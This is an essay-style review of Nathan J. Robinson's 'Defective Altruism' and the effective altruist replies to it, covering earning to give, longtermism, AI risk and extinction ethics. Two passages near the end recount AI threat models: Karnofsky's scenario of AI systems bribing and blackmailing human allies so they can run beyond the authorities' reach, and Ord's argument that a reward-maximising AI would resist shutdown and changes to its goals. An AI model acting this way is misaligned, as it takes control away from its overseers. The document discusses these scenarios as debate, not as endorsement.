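# Effective altruist responses to Nathan J. Robinson's "Defective Altruism"

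## What did Robinson argue in "Defective Altruism"?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good for others. It grew out of two small Oxford organisations, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023). Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, encourages people to commit a substantial part of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011, advises people on careers and ranks world problems by priority. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded both. The movement's other best-known thinker is the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer. In a newsletter, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) wrote that the movement's donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives.

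Nathan J. Robinson is one of effective altruism's fiercest critics on the left. He edits Current Affairs, a socialist magazine he co-founded in 2015 with his university roommate, according to Goodman's (2025) profile, *Utopia*. He has a law degree from Yale and a doctorate in sociology and social policy from Harvard, and his books, which Current Affairs lists on its *Our Team* page, include *Why You Should Be a Socialist*. In September 2022 he published *Defective Altruism*, a long polemic with fifteen footnotes. Effective altruists responded directly in only two short threads and a few blog posts. The threads appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, which the Centre for Effective Altruism builds and moderates. The user who started the first thread, *Defective Altruism article in Current Affairs Magazine*, complained of "the usual out-of-context quotes".

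When Robinson first encountered effective altruism, around 2013, he found it "rather compelling". The argument was that people have a duty to relieve suffering and many charities never check whether they succeed, so donors should look for the ones that do. He thought GiveWell, which evaluates charities on those lines, made plenty of sense. He objected to the next step, from doing good to doing the most good, and to the attempt to settle moral questions by arithmetic.

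### Earning to give

Robinson first criticizes the movement's career advice, beginning with a conversation he overheard. A graduate student sympathetic to EA was telling a law student that she shouldn't become a public defender. He said she would do more good at a corporate firm if she gave most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity. Effective altruists call taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income "earning to give." The argument relies on replaceability, the idea that a job's moral effect is the difference between your doing it and the next candidate doing it. If she didn't become a public defender, someone else would defend the same clients, but whoever took the corporate job in her place probably wouldn't give the salary away. As Robinson sums up this reasoning, by choosing to be a public defender she was essentially murdering the people her donations could have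 saved. She got angry, and the graduate student took her anger to mean that she couldn't handle the logic.

The scholarly version of the argument that Robinson attacks comes from MacAskill (2013), *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. MacAskill imagines a graduate, Sophie, who can earn $50,000 a year as a charity doctor, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two thirds of it. Her donations would pay for two charity workers instead of one, and she could pick a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that would have hired her. Half the benefit of her charity job would have happened anyway, because someone else would have filled the post. Combining these guesses (2 × 10 ÷ ½) gives an estimate that Sophie does 40 times as much good by earning and giving as by taking the charity job.

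MacAskill then applies the argument to jobs he calls "morally controversial". Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. If she declines, another engineer takes the job and the company emits as much carbon dioxide as before, or more, since the other engineer cares less. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. So the harm the company does gives her no reason to refuse.

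Robinson replies that one could defend a well-paid job as a concentration camp guard in the same way. MacAskill had anticipated this objection and classed such jobs separately as "reprehensible", but Robinson says it "remains unclear" where the line falls. MacAskill does give three grounds for the distinction: the moral reasons against such work, apart from its consequences, are much stronger; hardly any morally sensitive person could bring themselves to do it; and the attempt might discredit the idea of earning to give. Still, Robinson has a point, because one of MacAskill's tests depends only on whether the victims fare worse than they would have under a replacement, and a guard slightly kinder than his replacement would pass it.

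The advice later became stricter. MacAskill (2017) argued in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that people should almost never take a job that directly does serious harm, even when the good it would enable seems to outweigh the damage. Robinson attributes the change of emphasis to public relations, and quotes MacAskill's admission that featuring earning to give so prominently "may have been a mistake".

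Robinson also cites a lecture titled "Invest in Evil to Do More Good?", about a strategy its speaker called mission hedging. Under this strategy, a foundation that fights climate change buys fossil fuel shares. If the world burns more fuel, the shares rise and the foundation has more money when the problem is worst. It loses money if the world burns less, but then it also needs less. Robinson presents this as plainly odious and doesn't argue against the hedge. He also cites his result on an 80,000 Hours career quiz, which was management consultant. His last example is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major EA donor, whom 80,000 Hours had profiled as someone these arguments inspired. Robinson described Bankman-Fried's business as helping people commit fraud, and added an update when FTX collapsed that November.

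### The utilitarian core

Robinson thinks effective altruists keep reaching conclusions like these because EA rests on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He draws on the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's essay *Why I am not an effective altruist* (2022), which uses deliberately lurid examples. In one, a surgeon murders a stranger and shares out the organs among five dying patients, saving four lives on balance. In another, if all evils can be measured on a single scale, some number of hiccups outweighs one girl's death by shark attack, and a utilitarian should drop the girl in the water to prevent them. Hoel denies that such a scale exists. He argues that only some goods and evils can be ranked against each other, so the utilitarian's sum has no answer.

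In Hoel's terms, a movement with this "poison" at its origin can swallow it, by accepting what the surgeon does, or dilute it by adding exceptions, such as a rule against causing harm or a ban on fanaticism. Ptolemy similarly added circles upon circles to save a theory that put the Earth at the centre. If the movement dilutes the poison enough, all that remains is "help humanity", which hardly anyone disputes.

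Robinson accepts this dilemma in full and says that Hoel's essay "completely devastates" EA's philosophical underpinnings. He also accuses many effective altruists of keeping the repugnant conclusions and avoiding mentioning them. Hoel instead thought that EA's leaders had already chosen dilution, and he advised them to continue because he liked most of what they did in practice. Robinson acknowledges that Hoel likes what they do but says that he doesn't. So even if Hoel is right about the philosophy, Robinson still needs separate arguments against what effective altruists do.

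The dilemma also fails if there is a worthwhile position between full utilitarianism and platitude. Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that the core of EA is a view about how strong our reasons are to help people in need, plus a commitment to follow the best evidence on how to do it, and that someone can hold both without being a utilitarian. He compares a charity that saves three lives for every $5,000 with one that needs $20,000 to save one. The first saves twelve times as many lives with the same money. The advice to give to the first may have little philosophical content, but many donors don't follow it.

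### Taxes and mass movements

Robinson objects that the movement's leading thinkers hardly consider politics, and he cites the advice at the end of their books as evidence. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* closes by suggesting that readers give regularly, make a plan for bringing EA into their lives, join the mailing list and tell their friends. Singer's *The Life You Can Save* lists seven steps, and the one political step is to ask your representatives to direct foreign aid only to the world's poorest people. Neither *Doing Good Better* nor Singer's later *The Most Good You Can Do* mentions labour campaigns such as Fight for 15 or Justice for Janitors. Robinson says that if the aim is to move money from bankers to the poor, a tax does it far more effectively than waiting for individual bankers to be generous for thirty years.

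Berkey (2017) had already argued, in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, that the general form of this complaint isn't an objection to EA. If reforming institutions does the most good, then EA's principles imply that people should do that, and nothing in those principles rules out spending most of one's time and money on it. Robinson grants this. He writes that one could be a socialist effective altruist, and he himself believes that replacing capitalist institutions is the best way to help people flourish. But he separates the principles from "the actually-existing Effective Altruism movement", whose members "spend a lot of time debating how rich people should spend their money". Berkey had partly conceded this narrower point in his notes, where he acknowledged that EA's public outreach can give the impression of a preference for safe, certain benefits.

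Robinson doesn't address the other half of Berkey's argument, which concerns what one person should do given how few others are likely to join in. Berkey told Knowledge at Wharton that if millions of people were already working to reform the world economy, one more person might well do more good by joining them than by giving directly. But if such efforts will probably fail, that person has to weigh the odds of success against bed nets that certainly prevent malaria. When Robinson compares a tax with a banker's donations, he treats the tax as already in force and leaves out the odds of getting it passed.

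Robinson instead rejects this way of counting, mostly in the footnotes. He says that advice to maximise the difference a single person makes steers people away from projects where many people together could make a huge difference. Such a calculation rates teachers and nurses as low-impact. This is a reasonable worry about a movement that wants to grow, though it doesn't settle which job the law student should take.

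### People alive now and people to come

Robinson then turns to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in strong versions, the main one. He does not object to the mild version, saying that of course we should think about the future and that philosophers discussed justice between generations long before MacAskill. For his account of what longtermists add to this, he relies on Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian and prominent critic of EA. He later interviewed Torres for Current Affairs in *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023).

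They add an argument about numbers. On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, so every extra happy person is a gain. Robinson quotes MacAskill, who finds in this "a moral case for space settlement", and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines colossal numbers of simulated people across the universe. The total view also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of two trillion, so on the total view their world is better. Robinson calls the whole vision a plan to turn humanity into "a kind of cancer on the universe".

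Robinson is more sympathetic to the person-affecting view, on which making people happy matters but creating happy people is morally neutral. In a footnote, he notes that MacAskill rejects this intuition because he thinks it leads to a paradox, and refers readers to a hostile review of MacAskill's book for details. Longtermists prioritize existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Robinson accepts what the person-affecting view implies about extinction, writing, "Let the manatees have the planet, I say!" He cares more that the people who exist have good lives than that there should always be people.

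Robinson's practical objection is that longtermists give present suffering too little priority. He quotes the philosophers MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, who wrote that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers" when we evaluate actions. He then goes through 80,000 Hours' priorities, which ranked artificial intelligence first, followed by research into priorities, building the EA movement, and pandemics. Nuclear security and extreme climate change ranked lower. The organisation's staff reasoned that the world already spends over $640 billion a year on climate, so one more person adds less there, and that even 13 degrees of warming would probably not wipe out humanity directly. Robinson denies that the climate problem is under control and says the organisation has the science wrong, but he doesn't discuss the science.

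Robinson gives 80,000 Hours "great credit" for warning about pandemics before COVID-19, but he objects to its reasoning. If a pandemic matters chiefly because it might kill everyone, he argues, then whether poor people get the same care as rich people hardly matters. He counters that people have duties that depend on their position. Citizens have a duty to restrain their own country from atrocities, and this generation has a duty to deal with the problems it faces.

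### Artificial intelligence

Robinson admits he finds it hard to present the case for AI risk fairly, because he thinks it is "so unpersuasive and stupid". In his summary, computers become more powerful until they match human intelligence, then improve themselves until they can outwit us, and if we have programmed them badly, we can't stop them. He says we can learn a lot about EA from the fact that GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky moved from fighting poverty to working on AI risk.

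Robinson's best argument is that AI risk is unlike the risk from nuclear weapons. People who worry about AI often compare the two, saying we would have wanted to control the bomb before anyone had one. Robinson answers that the physicists who thought a bomb feasible could explain how to build it, whereas those who warn of superintelligent machines can't explain how to build one and argue mainly that such machines would be dangerous if they existed. He says they rely on weak inferences instead. 80,000 Hours reasoned that a powerful enough computer should be able to simulate a brain, and Karnofsky that a person whose neurons were replaced one by one with digital ones would notice no difference. Robinson objects that Karnofsky's argument assumes what it has to prove, that a machine can do everything a neuron does.

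Robinson is equally scornful of the probabilities people attach to catastrophe. He describes someone who concedes that the chance is small, say 2 percent, and then asks whether you want to take it. Robinson argues that the figure is invented and makes a hunch look scientific. He calls the rest of the case "(very creative!) dystopian fiction" and says people should ask for proof before worrying about monsters under the bed.

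Robinson sought expert support from Timnit Gebru, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, whom Google forced out after she produced a paper on how its AI projects could reinforce social injustice. When he told her of his doubts about a "hypothetical superintelligent computer monster", she replied that "you are correct and what they're selling is bullshit". Gebru is an expert, but her reply gives no argument, and Robinson's other main authority, Hoel, thinks effective altruists are right about AI safety. Three months later, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) made a stronger charge than Robinson's claim that the fear of superintelligence distracts people from real harms. She says that EA is driving the research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

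Robinson and Gebru both think AI can cause harm. Robinson expects convincing fake images and video, easier access to dangerous weapons, and heavy job losses, eventually among artists and designers too. He had already written about military drone swarms that pick their own targets. Gebru adds predictive policing and the use of AI to make oil and gas extraction more efficient. Robinson thinks which of these futures arrives depends on the political system people live under.

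As an alternative, Robinson writes, "There's already a form of effective altruism, and it's called socialism." He argues that doing good takes dedication and dull work alongside other people, and not much philosophy. He thinks EA is beyond redemption and tells its members to leave and help build the global Left. He notes that in his six years of running a magazine, no effective altruist had shown any interest in funding independent media. With tongue "only partly" in cheek, he invites them to prove their sincerity by writing large cheques to Current Affairs.

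## How did EA Forum users answer, and did Robinson misrepresent them?

The first EA Forum thread about the article, from September 2022, got seven comments and a vote score of 13. On 26 September a user called Peter_Layman, who had missed that thread, posted another link to the article, which got four comments and a score of 2.

The user who started the first thread called the article "pretty hack-y", thought it was biased towards socialism, and presented it as material for discussing how to deal with outside critics. The user doubted that Robinson's dismissal of AI risk would do much harm, because few people who work on AI safety probably read Current Affairs. Still, the user saw some "more substantive points" in the article and wrote most about diversity and climate change.

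On diversity, the user took Robinson's complaint to be that white men had written all of the movement's best-known books, and wanted statistics on whether EA has a problem. The user offered a small sample from an introductory course on AI safety, in which half of the technical group and a fifth of the governance group weren't white. The user also suggested giving talks on AI risk at schools with many non-white pupils. But Robinson was asking whose opinions count when the movement sets its priorities. *Defective Altruism* quotes Singer's reply to an interviewer who had pointed out that the thinkers Singer respected all seemed to be white men. Singer said he didn't know of much work by Africans that was "participating in the same discussion". Recruiting a more diverse group of participants doesn't address Robinson's question if they all study a list of problems that Oxford philosophers drew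 up.

The user was more critical about climate change. They found it understandable that effective altruists rank it below other problems, and allowed that the ranking might be fully justified in theory, but said it "isn't a good look". The ranking also makes it harder to build the movement, which 80,000 Hours treats as a high priority. An organiser in India or South America would have to recruit students while telling them that the floods and crop failures around them matter relatively less. The user expected the movement to end up with people who hold unusual moral views, or who are rich enough or far enough away not to suffer from climate change themselves. Robinson thinks the ranking is wrong, but the user's concern about recruitment would apply even if it were right.

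Another commenter thought it sad that Robinson had once been sympathetic to EA, and believed this sympathy had contributed to his advocacy for animals. Robinson, however, says that he supports animal rights but has never felt inclined to be an effective altruist.

In the second thread, Peter_Layman asked for specific rebuttals and called the article one of the most thorough assessments of EA he had seen from an outsider. One user asked which points he found compelling, but Layman didn't name any. The same user dismissed the article as the usual case against utilitarianism plus "straightforward misunderstandings of economic thinking", without saying what the misunderstandings were. Someone else linked to a reply by a philosophy student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. The rest of the thread was a link to the first thread and Layman's thanks for it.

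The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group with several members at the University of Bristol, also invited the city's EA society to discuss the article in person on 14 December 2022. Nine people came. The club's write-up, also titled *Defective Altruism*, is a poor guide to what the EA members thought, because it doesn't attribute opinions to individuals and one of the organisers produced it with ChatGPT. People at the meeting found the article very long and biased, and some said that effective altruists care more about poverty and animals than about AI. The write-up also records the view that EA leaves out campaigning for higher taxes because EA is voluntary, though anyone can do both. This doesn't answer Robinson's objection, because campaigning for a tax is voluntary too, and he thinks it does more good than donating.

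### The defence of earning to give

The longest reply in either thread defends the graduate student who told a law student not to become a public defender. The commenter, who warned that the reply was quick and not very well thought out, was frustrated that EA organisations and public figures had "basically conceded this argument". The commenter thought the graduate student's reasoning was right, except that it should also account for the slight change in a profession's pay when one more person enters it, and for the chance that the newcomer is better or worse at the job than whoever would otherwise have had it.

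The commenter then noted that Robinson's magazine, Current Affairs, prints and mails thousands of copies a month, which uses resources and adds to climate change. Robinson presumably accepts this because he thinks informing his readers does more good than the printing does harm. In the same way, the commenter argued, someone can take a job that does some harm if their donations do much more good.

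That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a job must do no harm at all, but Robinson hadn't claimed that. He attacked jobs with petrochemical and tobacco companies, where the product itself does the harm, and one can object to those and still accept a magazine's use of paper. The commenter also took Robinson's argument to be deontological, meaning that it rests on duties and prohibitions rather than consequences, and brought up Kant's categorical imperative. Robinson doesn't mention Kant, and argued instead that the reasoning used to defend these jobs would also excuse a concentration camp guard. To answer him, the commenter would have had to say which harms are too great for any donation to make up for, but wrote only that the benefits must "substantially outweigh" the harms.

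The reply's stronger argument is about scale. The commenter asked readers to imagine telling ten thousand parents that their children wouldn't get malaria pills this year because working as a stock trader would be wrong.

If the law student earned $200,000 a year at the corporate firm and gave away half, she would donate $100,000 a year. Singer's totals for the movement, $1.4 billion for 340,000 lives, work out to about $4,100 a life. At a more cautious $5,000 a life, her donations would save about 20 lives a year.

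Three things must be subtracted from this estimate. The lawyer who would otherwise have had her job might have given 2 percent of the salary, or $4,000, which could have saved 0.8 of a life. Her replacement as a public defender might also be less effective. Suppose her would-be clients together spend 20 more years in prison for each year she is away, and a year in prison is half as bad as losing a year of life. That equals 10 lost years, or 0.2 of a life if a child saved from malaria lives another 50 years. Finally, suppose her work for the firm's clients does more harm than another lawyer's would have, by the equivalent of one death a year. These deductions total 2 lives a year, leaving 18.

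All of these figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The deductions would have to be ten times as large for her to do as much good by staying a public defender, so the commenter's two corrections, though valid, make little difference here.

Robinson's doubt about whether bankers and lawyers will keep their promises makes a bigger difference. If she gives for 30 years, the net total is 540 lives saved. If instead there is a 10 percent chance each year that she stops giving for good but keeps the job, she gives for about 9.6 years on average and saves about 190 lives. The harms continue for all 30 years and take 60 lives, so the net total falls to about 130. That is still a lot of people, but it is less than a quarter of what the graduate student would have promised her.

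The example of the ten thousand parents could also mislead readers. Spread over ten thousand children, $100,000 is $10 each. If that pays for the pills and saves 20 lives, it prevents the death of 1 child in 500. The commenter accurately spoke of children going without pills, but readers could easily picture ten thousand deaths instead of about 20.

The concentration camp guard would also save about 20 lives a year if he earned the same salary, made the same donations and would otherwise be replaced by someone just as cruel. Anyone who thinks he should refuse the job needs a reason other than this arithmetic.

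The numbers also don't support the idea that a public defender is "essentially murdering" the people she could have saved, which is how Robinson summed up the graduate student's case. If failing to donate is murder, then every corporate lawyer who keeps the whole salary murders 20 people a year, and could save them without changing jobs. Robinson makes this point in a footnote to *Defective Altruism*, where he says the argument is a serious indictment of everyone already on Wall Street, yet the law student "apparently had the moral burden of making up for their stinginess".

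Robinson cares most about the comparison with politics, which depends on how much one person's campaigning raises the chance of success. Neither side estimates this. A hypothetical tax could raise $1 billion a year for the same malaria charities. If one person's year of campaigning raises the chance of getting the tax by 1 in 10,000, that year is worth $100,000 for each year the tax lasts, so the campaigner does more good than the lawyer if the tax lasts two years. If the chance rises by only 1 in 10 million, the tax would have to last a thousand years for the campaigner to do as much good as the lawyer. Robinson writes as if the chance were good, while the commenter wrote as if it were poor, saying that nobody can wave a magic wand and that working only for systemic change leaves many people without medicine they need now.

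The commenter did agree with Robinson about the background situation, seeing "something deeply unjust" about a random American lawyer deciding whether people die of malaria. The commenter wished that critics would engage with the hard tradeoffs this creates and that effective altruists would explain them better. The commenter also thought that avoiding the subject of earning to give makes the moral stakes look smaller than they are.

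### Did Robinson quote people fairly?

The user who started the first thread accused Robinson of quoting Toby Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom out of context but gave no example. The same charge had already come up in an argument with Torres, who supplied Robinson with several of the quotations he used. Torres had published essays against longtermism in the magazine Aeon and in Current Affairs. On 13 December 2021 the forum user "ab" answered both in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*. Effective altruists took far more interest in that reply than in either thread about Robinson. *Criticism of effective altruist causes*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists it with 249 points and 31 comments.

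The reply accuses Torres of selective quotation, citing a line from Bostrom that Robinson also uses. Torres quoted Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" but left out the sentence's opening words, "[f]or standard utilitarians". According to the reply, Bostrom was working out what follows from one ethical view and wasn't endorsing it.

Robinson avoids Torres's mistake by saying that Bostrom was speaking of "the basic utilitarian framework", which restores the missing condition. He then uses the line as evidence of what 80,000 Hours thinks about pandemics. It is evidence of that only if 80,000 Hours accepts the utilitarian framework, which Robinson asserts throughout and many effective altruists deny.

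In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson usually quotes enough of the original for a reader to see the qualifications. When he misrepresents people, he mostly does it in his own sentences around the quotations.

For instance, Robinson reports, via Torres, that Bostrom looks down on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and gives aid to the world's poor as an example, outside the quotation marks. The example is a reasonable guess at what Bostrom's view implies, since he thinks reducing existential risk does far more good than anything else, which makes every other project suboptimal. But Robinson's wording makes it sound as if Bostrom had sneered at poor people's needs, and the quoted words don't show that.

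Robinson also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, again through Torres, but calls him only a "prominent Effective Altruist". Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". Robinson is entitled to quote this startling claim. A longtermist can reach it by assuming that people in rich countries contribute more to innovation and growth, so saving them helps later generations more. Many people will find the claim repellent even with the reasoning spelled out.

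Robinson uses the line to support Torres's charge that longtermism excuses people from worrying about global poverty, but the charge doesn't follow from it. Beckstead's claim applies only when other things are equal, a condition Robinson quotes and then ignores. Other things are not equal, because saving a life costs much less in a poor country. Suppose saving a life in a rich country did ten times as much good but cost a hundred times as much. A donor who accepted Beckstead's claim would still do ten times as much good with the same money by giving to the poor country.

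Robinson's criticism of MacAskill and Greaves is better supported. They wrote that in evaluating actions we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Robinson keeps the qualifiers "in the first instance" and "often", and concludes that longtermism doesn't give much weight to immigration jails, the cost of housing or healthcare. That is a fair description of what someone who followed this advice would work on. If short-run effects only break ties, cheaper housing will rarely affect which action they choose unless it also changes the distant future.

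Robinson's broader summary is less careful. He says that for longtermists the very distant future deserves "far more" care than anyone now living. That could mean that a person living now counts for less than a person living later, which the quoted passage doesn't say. Its argument depends on how many people are affected. Suppose one policy helps a million people now and another can be expected to help a billion people in the future. If everyone counts equally, the second policy wins by 999 million people. Ignoring the million people alive now would raise that margin to a billion, but the second policy wins either way.

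Robinson is least fair to 80,000 Hours. He quotes its staff at length on climate change, including the sentence "We'd love to see more people working on this issue". They called it a serious problem but said they'd be even more excited for someone to work on their top priorities, partly because so much money already goes to the climate. Robinson comments, "Yeah, other people clearly have the climate problem under control." The staff hadn't said that, and a problem can attract a lot of money and still be far from solved. He also says that, according to 80,000 Hours, people who choose to work on climate change "probably won't be as morally good" as those who choose certain other problems. The passage he quotes is about how much difference people make, not how good they are.

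Robinson makes a similar mistake about war. He writes that 80,000 Hours considers recruiting more effective altruists "a more obvious moral priority than stopping warfare between nuclear-armed great powers". Shortly before, he had reported that it lists great-power conflict among the issues that "could be as pressing" as its top priorities but that it has studied less. So the difference in rank partly reflects how much research the organisation had done. Robinson could fairly have objected that an organisation so interested in priorities should have studied great-power war sooner, but he doesn't.

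The clearest misrepresentation concerns Karnofsky. Robinson quotes him saying that he moved from helping low-income people to planning for "speculative future technologies" because the stakes are so high. In the same sentence, Karnofsky says he "still think[s]" the poverty work "is one of the best things to work on". Robinson then puts a different speech in quotation marks, as something a person "can say in all seriousness", in which the speaker has given up evidence-backed poverty relief to stop Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, because it is "the most rational use of my time". Karnofsky didn't say this. Readers will probably recognise it as satire, and his real words are just above it, but the parody leaves out his high opinion of the work he left.

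Karnofsky did bring up the films himself. Robinson quotes him as saying that AI could produce a future "like in the Terminator movies", but the quotation is too short to show how closely he meant the comparison. The longer passage that Robinson quotes later isn't much like the films. In it, AI systems win human allies through bribes, blackmail and sincere promises, and have these allies buy property where the systems can run beyond the authorities' reach.

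Robinson also admits in a footnote that effective altruists say they aren't strict utilitarians. He imagines a billionaire who offers to save 1,000 lives if he may set a homeless man on fire, and says he has never heard an effective altruist defend such a deal. But in the main text, he says that many of them hold on to utilitarianism's repugnant conclusions and avoid mentioning them. He gives no example of anyone doing that with a case like the billionaire's. Instead, he argues that investing in harmful companies to donate the profits, which effective altruists have openly defended, is "not much different".

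Ord has less reason to complain than anyone else named in the first thread. Robinson quotes a full paragraph from Ord's book *The Precipice*. In it, Ord argues that an AI system built to maximise a reward would resist being switched off, even without fear or a survival instinct, because it would get less reward once it was off. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its goals and try to acquire more resources. The quotation includes each step of the argument, but Robinson doesn't say which one he thinks is wrong.

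## How did Robinson's opponents defend longtermism and the priority of AI risk?

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has also written for Current Affairs, thinks socialists should be longtermists, whereas Robinson treats longtermism and socialism as rivals. Lovely (2022) addressed *The socialist case for longtermism* to the left in general, and Jacobin published it on 13 September, the same month as "Defective Altruism". He pointed out that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, it has about 700,000 years left, so far more people will live in the future than are alive now. Socialists want to move power from the ruling class to working people, but Lovely thinks they sometimes overlook the power that everyone alive has over people who don't exist yet.

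In Jacobin, Lovely borrows an example from Derek Parfit. Someone breaks a bottle in the woods, and a hundred years later the glass cuts a young girl. The person who broke it isn't blameless just because the girl didn't exist at the time. Lovely concludes that we shouldn't discount people for living far in the future, any more than for living on the other side of the world. He thinks this fits perfectly with "socialist common sense".

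Robinson could agree with all of that, since he accepts that we should think about the future. But the example supports only part of the longtermist case. The glass hurts a girl who will exist whether or not anyone breaks the bottle, but if humanity dies out before her time, she will never exist to be hurt. So someone can agree with Lovely about the bottle and still think, as Robinson does, that it doesn't matter whether there are any people in a hundred thousand years.

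The example also doesn't show how much weight the future should get against the present. To argue that it should get a lot, longtermists rely on the number of future people. If 100 million people were born each year for 700,000 years, there would be 70 trillion of them, almost 9,000 for each person alive today. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley start from the enormous number of people who could exist and add that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens, which leads them towards strong longtermism. A socialist who accepts the bottle example can still object to this argument, because the 70 trillion only matter to our decisions if something we do now predictably makes their lives better or worse.

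Lovely thinks that socialism would make the long-term future better. In *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk Is That It Sounds Like Science Fiction*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog summarizes Lovely's argument as saying that socialism is good, so it will be good for the long-term future, so left-wingers should become longtermists. Venkatesh (2025) argues along related lines in a philosophy journal article, *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, that concern for long-term welfare supports anticapitalism. Robinson had already granted that one could be a socialist effective altruist, so he needn't object to either Lovely or Venkatesh. But longtermism doesn't settle whether socialism or capitalism is better for the future, and a longtermist who credits capitalism with lifting huge numbers of people out of poverty will draw the opposite conclusion.

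In a 2024 interview for Clearer Thinking, *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?*, Lovely said that he was drawn to both movements at around the same time, after Donald Trump's election and a job at the consultancy McKinsey, where he served some "unsavory clients". He said that people in both movements take seriously the idea that a stranger overseas matters as much as a neighbour, and notice that some people have billions of dollars while others die for lack of $5,000. Effective altruists respond that people should donate more, while socialists respond that society allocates its resources badly. Lovely thinks that socialism explains why some people have so much money, a question effective altruists rarely ask.

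Lovely told Clearer Thinking that most of the tension is in practice, because EA has relied on billionaires and prefers technical fixes and quiet influence to mass movements. Robinson makes the same complaints and concludes that people should leave EA. Lovely thinks the divide between EA and mass movements is less clear, because many of EA's animal advocates organise protests and some people connected to EA now protest against AI companies.

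### Does it matter if humanity dies out?

Robinson returned to extinction in early 2025, in the Current Affairs article *We Should Be Neither 'Anti-Natalist' Nor 'Pro-Natalist'*. He was responding to Elizabeth Bruenig, who had argued in The Atlantic that the left should support pronatalism, the principle that having children is good and society should promote it. Bruenig suggested that anyone who wants humankind to continue is already some kind of pronatalist. Robinson replied that he sees no obvious obligation to keep humanity going indefinitely. If our species goes extinct in the very long run, he wrote, "I do not think that is a matter of moral concern."

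He agrees that children are good but denies that people therefore ought to have them, because he isn't a utilitarian and doesn't think there is a duty to maximise value. He thinks we should care for the people who are born, but that we have no duty to make sure people are born. In his view, the state should help anyone who wants children to afford them, and stay neutral on whether people want them. He also thinks Bruenig's worry is far-fetched, because world population is still growing and humanity will continue as long as some groups have more than enough children to replace themselves.

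Robinson is indifferent to humanity slowly dwindling away, but he doesn't want anyone to kill it off. In the same Current Affairs article, he says climate catastrophe and nuclear war are the most serious threats to humanity's future, and that preventing them is the most urgent task.

Danny Wardle replied on Substack and cross-posted the reply to the EA Forum on 22 March 2025. The Forum post got 2 points and five comments, including an automatic summary. Wardle accuses Robinson and Torres of adopting "bizarre views of their own" because they dislike longtermists and the tech billionaires who support them.

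Wardle would not press a hypothetical button that massively improved the life of everyone on Earth but guaranteed human extinction in 200 years, perhaps through sterilisation or because the universe becomes uninhabitable.

On the total view, leaving the button alone is clearly better. Suppose each year of human life at today's population and wellbeing counts as 1, and pressing the button doubles wellbeing for the 200 years that would remain. Pressing it gives a total of 400. Leaving it alone gives 700,000 if humanity lasts as long as Lovely's typical mammal species.

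Robinson rejects that sum, but he can still refuse to press the button because it would sterilise or kill the people alive in 200 years, who had no say. He thinks people should be able to have children if they want them, so he can object on their behalf without caring about extinction as such.

A better test would be a world in which everyone is well looked after and freely decides not to have children. Wardle thinks this would be bad too, because it would end all human relationships, culture, knowledge and consciousness. Robinson could answer that nobody would be left to miss them. So the two have different intuitions about a world without people, and Wardle gives Robinson little reason to change his.

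Wardle is right, though, that you don't have to be a utilitarian to regret the end of human culture. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a general defence that isn't about Robinson, similarly argues that total utilitarianism strongly supports longtermism but longtermism doesn't depend on it. Much of Robinson's case against longtermism consists of objections to utilitarianism and the total view. Even if he refuted both, he would still have to answer people who want humanity to survive for other reasons.

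A stronger argument against Robinson's neutrality, which Wardle doesn't use, is the paradox that MacAskill sees in the person-affecting view. Robinson mentions it only in a footnote. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 50, or the same child with a wellbeing of 100. If creating a happy person is neutral, having the child at either level is exactly as good as having no child. It follows that 50 is as good as 100, which is absurd, since the child is better off at 100. Robinson could escape by saying that having a child is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to having none. But then he needs to explain how to choose between options that can't be ranked.

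Wardle instead argues that the person-affecting view supports longtermism, because most versions of it require us to care about future people who will exist whatever we do. But Robinson already says he wants the people who exist in the future to live well, and Wardle's argument protects fewer people than it seems to. A carbon tax, for example, changes where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. After a few centuries, almost everyone alive might be someone who would not have existed without the tax. On the versions Wardle describes, we would owe those people very little, and we would owe them more under Robinson's rule of caring for whoever comes to exist.

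Wardle also appeals to self-interest. Young people alive today will grow old and depend on younger workers. Savings won't solve this, because too few workers would produce too few goods, and prices would rise. This is a good reason to want another generation, which will have the same reason to want the next. But it is a reason to want enough workers, so it would disappear if machines could do the work.

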